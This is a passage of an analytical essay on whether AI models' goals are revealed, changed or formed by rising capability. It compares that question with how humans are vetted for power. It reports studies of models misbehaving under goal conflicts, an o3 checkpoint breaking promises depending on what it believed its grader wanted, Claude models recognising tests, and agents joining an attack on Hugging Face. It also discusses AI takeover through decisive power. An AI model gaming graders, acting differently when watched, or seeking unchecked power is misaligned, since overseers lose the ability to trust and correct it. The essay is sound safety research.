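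Järviniemi and colleagues found some evidence that more capable models are more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and people's. The effect was especially large in the Claude 4.5 models, particularly in a setting where an employee asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When the goals conflicted, these models often asked for clarification instead of sending the email, and this counted as misconduct. The researchers thought a cautious assistant might reasonably do this, so the trend need not reflect bad motives.

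The result on whether misconduct would work is the most relevant to the inequality. A system that weighs its chances should misbehave less when misbehaving would achieve nothing. But varying whether misconduct would work had only small effects, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that consequences do not strongly drive the models' misconduct. Models may be responding more to what stands out in the story. However, the researchers made this feature subtler than the conflicts and threats, and they don't know whether the models noticed it.

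The comparison between capability groups is also a comparison between developers. All three of Meta's models are in the least capable group, all three of Google's are in the next, and the two most capable groups contain only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The effect of irrelevant material, at least, clearly varied by developer. More of it made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, and made almost no difference to Google's. A trend across the groups, or the lack of one, could therefore come from how each company trains its models rather than from capability.

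The settings were also not typical of ordinary use. The first versions produced almost no misconduct, so the researchers adjusted them until some appeared. To avoid favouring their own expectations, they tested each adjustment on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. The recent Claude models often recognised they were being tested, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### An experiment that could separate the hypotheses

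When studies compare different models, the models differ in both capability and training. A better experiment would vary the two separately, using an early checkpoint, a later one from the same run, and a third trained from the early one by a different method until it was as capable as the later one. For example, the later checkpoint might have learned from graders it could fool, and the third from worked examples or from graders that were much harder to fool. Testers would then run each checkpoint with light scaffolding and with heavy scaffolding (long reasoning budgets, good tools and plenty of memory).

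| Comparison | Reveal | Change | Formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint, with light and then heavy scaffolding | Behaves more like the later checkpoint | Behaves much as before | Becomes more consistent between runs and prompts |
| Later checkpoint, with heavy and then light scaffolding | Behaves more like the early checkpoint | Keeps its new behaviour | Becomes less consistent |
| Two equally capable checkpoints with different training | Behave alike | Behave differently | Are equally consistent, perhaps in different directions |

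The testers would have to record both how often a model misbehaves and how much this varies with the wording of the prompt, because the formation hypothesis is mostly about the variation. Its supporters would also have to decide in advance whether capability from scaffolding counts. If goals can form only in the weights, heavy scaffolding should have no effect on an early checkpoint. The change hypothesis predicts the same, so only comparing differently trained checkpoints could tell the two hypotheses apart.

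Heavy scaffolding lengthens the prompt as well as adding ability, and irrelevant text alone altered the conduct of some models in the AI Security Institute's experiment. Testers should therefore include a dummy scaffold that adds the same amount of text but no help. They should also match the checkpoints' performance on the tasks in the test, since two models with the same average score can succeed at different ones. They would need nearly 600 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a misconduct rate of 2 per cent from one of 5 per cent. They would also need several training runs of each kind, because two runs of the same recipe can fail in different places.

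Researchers have run parts of this design.

| Checkpoint | Light scaffolding | Heavy scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Højmark and colleagues on o3; vigji on Olmo 3 | No measurement of goals |
| Later, from the same run | Højmark and colleagues on o3; vigji on Olmo 3 | No measurement of goals |
| Equally capable, with different training | Partly: Højmark and colleagues on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 with and without training to cheat | Not run |

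The comparison of models with and without training to cheat comes closest to varying training alone, but it was designed to test whether the method could detect cheats, not to hold capability equal. The right-hand column is nearly empty. Hägele and colleagues varied reasoning budgets and averaged repeated answers with the weights fixed, but they measured whether errors were consistent, not what the models were pursuing. The Hugging Face break-in showed what a group of agents did with an unplanned form of scaffolding, but there was no matching group of isolated agents to compare them with.

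Even the full design would cover only the capability levels that scaffolding can reach. If heavy scaffolding raised an early checkpoint to the level of a model released a year later, and its goals turned out to be the same, the next year's training could still change them. The three hypotheses might also each be true of different traits. A model's liking for high scores could come from training, while its aversion to lying could have been there from the start.

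The most useful missing experiment is probably a test of the early o3 checkpoint with heavy scaffolding. With light scaffolding, its rate of promise-breaking differed by 16 points depending on what it believed the grader wanted, and the late checkpoint's differed by 78. OpenAI could give the early checkpoint enough reasoning time and tools to match the late one on the same coding tasks, then measure the difference again. If it rose to near 78 points, the early checkpoint would already have had most of the late one's concern for its grader. If it stayed near 16, the training in between would be the likelier source of that concern. Outsiders could run the same test on Olmo 3, whose checkpoints are public, but its training does not seem to have produced this effect.

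## How people are vetted for power they do not yet hold

Voters choosing a president and directors choosing a chief executive have to predict how a candidate will behave in an office unlike anything in the candidate's past. Their record shows how accurate such predictions can be for human candidates, and their institutions show how they respond when a prediction is wrong.

### A ring and a course of tests

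In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd, usually called Gyges, who finds a ring that makes him invisible. He gets himself sent to court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. He argues that both men would behave alike, because people act justly only when they fear the consequences of acting unjustly.

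The ring is an unusually clean version of "if it could" because it gives the shepherd new access and leaves his mind as it was. This avoids the difficulties that arise when power comes from further training, but Glaucon still has no way to check his answer. Socrates argues over most of the book that a just person's soul is in good order and that such a person would have no use for the ring. But this doesn't help a city identify its just citizens, and Glaucon has already pointed out that a perfectly unjust man would have a reputation for justice.

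Plato proposed choosing rulers by testing them. Overseers watch the future guardians from childhood to see whether they hold on to the belief that they must do what is best for the city. He thought people lose such beliefs against their will, through argument, the passing of time, pain, pleasure or fear. So the overseers set tasks that invite forgetting and deception, impose hardships, and expose the candidates to terrors and then to pleasures, much as trainers test colts by leading them into noise. Those who pass spend fifteen years in lesser commands and offices, and those who also do well there govern from the age of fifty. Plato did not trust the tests completely, since he also forbade the guardians to own private property or handle gold.

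These tests vary the temptation and pressure a candidate faces while the candidate's power stays small. They work only if people with great power behave much as they did when they had little.

### Does power change people or reveal them?

Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017) takes its theme from Michelle Obama's remark that the presidency "doesn't change who you are. It reveals who you are." Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt suggests that it does change people. Sturm and Antonakis's review *Interpersonal Power* (2015) allows that both may be right, since power seems able to change people profoundly and also frees them to express who they already are.

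Observing real leaders can't easily show whether power makes people selfish, because selfish people may be keener to get power. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with students at a Swiss business school in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). They used a version of the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the others have no say. The leaders were anonymous and nobody could retaliate, so they could act selfishly without being punished.

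In the first experiment, the researchers made 162 of 478 students leaders, each with one or three followers. By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that each follower got 20 more, or take 50 more while the followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders could also take 150 more while the followers lost 180 in total. Both selfish options slightly reduced the group's total earnings. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later used the same design with 149 leaders in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019).

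| Leader's position | Chose a selfish option, Bendahan and colleagues (model estimate) | Chose a selfish option, Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

The effect of having more options appeared both times, but the effect of having more followers did not. The effect of options is still a little fragile, since it was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues put back 14 leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to be anonymous.

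Bendahan and colleagues explain the leaders' choices with a formula. Let x be how much a leader takes, l the gain from each unit of x, and n the most that the group's norms allow. A leader with power p and starting money L gets a benefit of

U(x) = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0)

where c(p) is the discomfort of going one unit past the norm. A leader goes past the norm only if l is greater than c(p). The researchers assume that c falls as power grows, so power changes the leader by dulling this discomfort.

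But the results could also occur if leaders' values did not change at all. Suppose a leader feels the same discomfort at breaking the norm however much she takes, and avoiding that discomfort is worth 100 points to her. She won't break the norm for 50 points but will for 150, so adding the fourth option changes what she does without changing her values. Arbital's fable about smiles has the same structure, with a fixed goal and a wider set of plans. Giurge and colleagues' counts give some support to this explanation. About 25 per cent of leaders without the fourth option took the smaller selfish option, and so did about 29 per cent of those who had both. Most of the extra selfishness came from the 22 per cent who took the new, larger prize. The effect of the number of followers could also occur without a change in values, because three followers share the loss and each loses 20 points instead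 of 60.

### Honest leaders and powerful ones

The second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues followed 168 leaders over time. Several weeks beforehand, the students filled in a personality questionnaire that included a measure of honesty. Just before the game, everyone said which option a responsible leader should choose. About 3 per cent named the selfish one, and the researchers told the players this result. The leaders then made fifteen decisions in three stages. A random group of 72 gained two more followers in the second stage and the more selfish fourth option in the third, while the other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

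Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 47 per cent of those with little power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power. The students' stated views on what a leader should do were therefore a poor guide to how they acted as leaders, especially when they had more power.

Leaders who scored one standard deviation higher on the honesty questionnaire started about a third of a standard deviation lower in selfish choices. But honesty did not clearly reduce the effect of power. With 168 leaders, the study could have missed a modest protective effect. Testosterone, measured from saliva, predicted the change better. Power increased selfish choices more than twice as much in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low.

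If honest leaders start out less corrupt and power then makes everyone more corrupt by about the same amount, testing people while they have little power can show which of two candidates is the better choice, but not whether either will be good enough. An employer who has to appoint somebody mostly needs to know which candidate is better, whereas the claim that a model would not take over depends on whether that model is good enough.

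*Does power corrupt or enable?* gives character a larger role in how people use power. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) used a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment to study moral identity, which is roughly how central being fair, kind and honest is to a person's self-image. When they felt powerful, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly and people with a strong one acted less selfishly. The researchers attributed the difference to moral awareness, which feeling powerful reduced in the first group and increased in the second. Nautilus describes a Dutch study with a similar pattern, in which four players could take tokens from a pool of 400 before the experimenters doubled what was left and shared it out. Competitive and individualistic players took more if the experimenters had called them leaders, but cooperative players did not.

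If this is right, good vetting is possible, because a candidate's character determines how power will affect them. But the laboratory studies often made people feel powerful by having them write about a time when they had power over somebody. This reveals what the study is about, so participants may act as they think powerful people are supposed to act. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) reports that 54 per cent of the methods in 399 experiments relied on priming of this kind, in which people recall, imagine or act out having power.

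An online study of 1,632 people compared priming with real power. Some participants recalled having power, while others controlled how many lottery tickets five strangers would receive. Primed participants were more likely to guess the hypothesis than those given real power. Power made people report a slightly greater willingness to take risks, but it had no significant effect on either of two choices with real money at stake. This result concerns risk-taking, not selfishness, so it doesn't refute DeCelles and colleagues. But it suggests caution about any effect that depends on a remembered feeling, and there is a similar doubt about whether a model that believes it has power behaves like one that has it.

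Attempts to repeat other results in this field have had mixed success. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* describes three preregistered studies, in which the researchers fixed their plans in advance. In the first two, priming changed neither how powerful people felt nor how much they cared about their reputations. Lammers and colleagues defend the method, finding that its effects on confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour depend on how easily people can recall a time when they had power. On this account, a study could fail because its participants struggled to recall such a time. *Social status and unethical behavior* (2023) repeated two well-known field studies of a related claim, that people of higher social status behave less ethically, and found no evidence for it.

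The firmest result from the experiments with real stakes is that people with more ways to enrich themselves at others' expense use them more often. The experiments give weaker evidence that a questionnaire can identify the people who won't. The players were also students deciding about sums of less than $100, a much smaller temptation than those of high office.

### Forecasts for real offices

US Supreme Court justices make a better test of forecasting because people form views of them before they take office, their votes are public, and many serve for decades. In *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices*, Segal and Cover (1989) measured justices' values without using their votes, since explaining votes by earlier votes would be circular. They scored every nominee from −1 (conservative) to +1 (liberal) using editorials that four newspapers, two liberal and two conservative,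 had published before each confirmation.

For justices appointed between 1953 and 1988, these scores correlated at 0.80 with how often a justice voted for the liberal side in civil liberties cases. That is a strong result for a forecast made before the justice joined the Court. Segal, Epstein and colleagues then added two later justices and eleven earlier ones in *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices Revisited* (1995).

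| Justices appointed by | Correlation with civil liberties votes | Correlation with economic votes |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt and Truman | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Presidents from Eisenhower to George H. W. Bush | 0.80 | 0.61 |

The method had seemed to work well for the justices on whom Segal and Cover developed it, but it did much worse for earlier justices. The older editorials dealt mostly with economics, which might explain the poor forecasts on civil liberties, but the forecasts of economic votes were even poorer. Two justices accounted for much of the error. William O. Douglas, who had pleased the *Wall Street Journal* by running the Securities and Exchange Commission fairly, looked moderate in the editorials. The formula predicted that he would take the liberal side in 54 per cent of civil liberties cases, but he did so in 88 per cent. Robert Jackson looked thoroughly liberal, largely because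 two editorials mentioned his loyalty to Roosevelt's New Deal. The formula predicted 66 per cent for him, but the actual figure was 40 per cent.

Some predictions in the better group were also far off. Warren Burger and Harry Blackmun, both nominated by Richard Nixon, had the same score of −0.77, but Burger voted for the liberal side in 30 per cent of civil liberties cases and Blackmun in 52 per cent.

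A career average also hides changes over time. In 2005 President George W. Bush said his nominee Harriet Miers would be the same person with the same philosophy in twenty years. She withdrew, so his prediction could not be checked. But *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) tested the assumption behind it and found that nearly every justice since the 1930s had moved left or right, some more than once. Their *On the perils of drawing inferences about Supreme Court justices* (2008) adds that a justice who votes to restrict privacy rights in the first term may vote the other way within a decade. Scholars also disagree about how reliable a guide a justice's early votes are. According to the same article, one scholar found most justices unstable in their first year, another found the problem not widespread enough to matter much, and a third group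 found that about half the justices needed time to settle.

Some of this drift may reflect changes in the cases the court hears rather than in the justices' views. Researchers commonly measure drift with Martin-Quinn scores, which place justices on a scale according to how they vote, so a justice whose views stay fixed can appear to move if the court starts hearing different kinds of case. Farnsworth (2007) discusses the limits of these scores, with special attention to drift.

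Political leaning is also easier to forecast than abuse of power. Nominees have usually spent a career showing which side they favour, and their supporters want to know. Someone who means to abuse an office has a strong reason to hide that intention until the appointment is secure.

Companies have a different problem because the old job may call for different skills from the new one. Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, studied sales workers at 131 firms. The firms tended to promote their best sellers to manager, yet the better a new manager had been at selling, the worse the manager's team tended to do afterwards. A history of sharing sales with colleagues was a better sign, but firms gave it less weight than it deserved. The firms may have favored sales records deliberately, since the prospect of promotion also encourages people to sell. People who judge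 an AI model by its scores on ordinary tasks may also be relying on the wrong evidence.

### What institutions do about weak forecasts

Few institutions stake everything on a forecast of this quality. They arrange matters so that a wrong one does less harm.

When people are promoted in steps, each forecast only has to cover a small increase in power. Someone who has managed ten people well can probably manage thirty. The method works best if misuse of power grows gradually, and the experiment by Bendahan and colleagues suggests that it may not. Among the leaders who gained power, the estimated share who chose selfishly in all five rounds rose from 20 per cent in the first stage to 25 per cent in the second, then to 39 per cent in the third, when the largest prize appeared. The small rise in the second stage would have given little warning of the larger one in the third.

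Promoting people in steps also works badly against abusers who can wait. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates would abuse the highest office, and that each of four lower offices exposes half of the remaining abusers. The chance that the person appointed is an abuser then falls from 10 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. If five of the ten behave perfectly until they reach the highest office, the chance falls only to about 5.6 per cent. If all ten do, it stays at 10 per cent.

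Probation lets an employer reverse a bad appointment in the early months, when doing so is easiest. But probationers know when it ends, so they have the same reason to be cautious until then as a model that suspects it is being tested.

Dividing power protects people even when a forecast is wrong, because one bad appointee can't do much alone. Suppose each of nine judges has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to back an unlawful seizure of power, and five votes are needed. If the judges' characters are independent, the chance that five or more would agree is about 1 in 1,100. The protection comes from the judges being different people, chosen at different times by different presidents.

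**Fixed terms** limit how long a forecast of someone's conduct has to hold. A forecast for a four-year term has much less time to go wrong than one for a Supreme Court justice, who has no fixed term and may serve for thirty years. This is one reason why justices' drift matters so much.

**Removal** is the last resort. It requires somebody else to keep enough power to carry it out, and even then it can be hard to use. The House of Representatives has impeached only one Supreme Court justice, Samuel Chase in 1804, and the Senate acquitted him. So the justices' behaviour depends heavily on the other safeguards, including that they need one another's votes and need officials to carry out their rulings.

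### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Vetting works as well as it does for people partly because the person who takes office is the same person others have observed, because many people have held similar offices before, and because others can usually remove them. How far each of these holds for an AI model depends on how it would gain power.

| | Promoted person | Same checkpoint with new access or tools | Newly trained successor |
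|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the same individual that people watched earlier? | Yes, though its conduct may drift | Yes, the weights are the same, though tools may change its conduct | No |
| Have others held a similar office? | Many, for most offices | Many for ordinary work, none for decisive power | Many for ordinary work, but from different recipes; none for decisive power |
| Can others take the power back? | Usually | Yes, until it becomes decisive | Yes, until it becomes decisive |

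A fixed checkpoint has more continuity than a person, because its weights stay the same as they were during testing, while a person's brain changes every day. If someone gives the model a password to a government's computers, its situation is close to that of a promoted official, and in some ways the model is easier to judge. Testers can expose a thousand identical copies to different temptations, and no copy remembers what happened to the others. Plato's overseers had only one of each candidate, and a student who has played the leader once can't repeat the exercise as if for the first time. But testers would still be using Plato's kind of test, with small or pretend powers, so their tests would have the same main weakness.

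The comparison is weaker for a model that becomes more capable through further training. People also learn on the job, but new managers don't usually go through thousands of simulated attempts at managing, with rewards that reshape their motives. A successor trained from scratch is more like a new candidate from the same school. A school's good reputation is some evidence about its graduates, but no appointments board would accept one graduate's references in place of another's. Developers resemble a school in one useful way, since they decide what the successor learns.

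A record of past holders lets forecasters find out which signs matter. Segal and Cover needed decades of votes to learn that editorials were a good guide, and Benson and colleagues needed the results of many promotions to learn that strong sales were a poor one. Nobody has a record of models that gained decisive power and how they behaved beforehand. The record of models doing ordinary work is large, but it covers only a small number of independent training runs, and a million copies of one model are closer to one office-holder than to a million.

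Even a person's long record can fail to predict how they will act when conditions change, as it did for the justices of the 1940s. Those justices were still human lawyers in the same court, whereas a model holding a kind of power nobody has held would be in a situation even less like any on record.

The same shortage of independent individuals weakens divided powers. If copies of one model held all nine seats in the earlier example, each with the same 10 per cent chance of being willing to back the seizure, the chance that five or more would back it could be close to 10 per cent instead of 1 in 1,100. Different prompts would make the copies vary somewhat, and models from different developers would vary more. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face, nearly all running on one model, mostly joined in once others had begun, whereas a separation of powers needs members who will refuse to join.

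In one respect, it is easier to take power back from a model than from a person. A developer that controls the computers a model runs on can switch it off, restore an older version or cut its access within minutes, without an election or a trial. It is therefore sensible to give AI systems more responsibility in steps, with probation lasting as long as the developer likes. Taking power back becomes harder when other people run copies of the weights or when an organisation comes to depend on the model's work, much as it is harder to dismiss an official whom nobody else can replace.

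Decisive power is, by definition, power whose use nobody could stop or reverse. Human history has nothing quite like it. Even an absolute ruler needs soldiers, tax collectors and guards who can refuse, and every ruler dies. Elections, fixed terms and impeachment work only if others can still take power back. A developer can give a model more power step by step as long as each step can be undone, but it would have to decide whether to grant decisive power based only on a forecast of how the model would use it.
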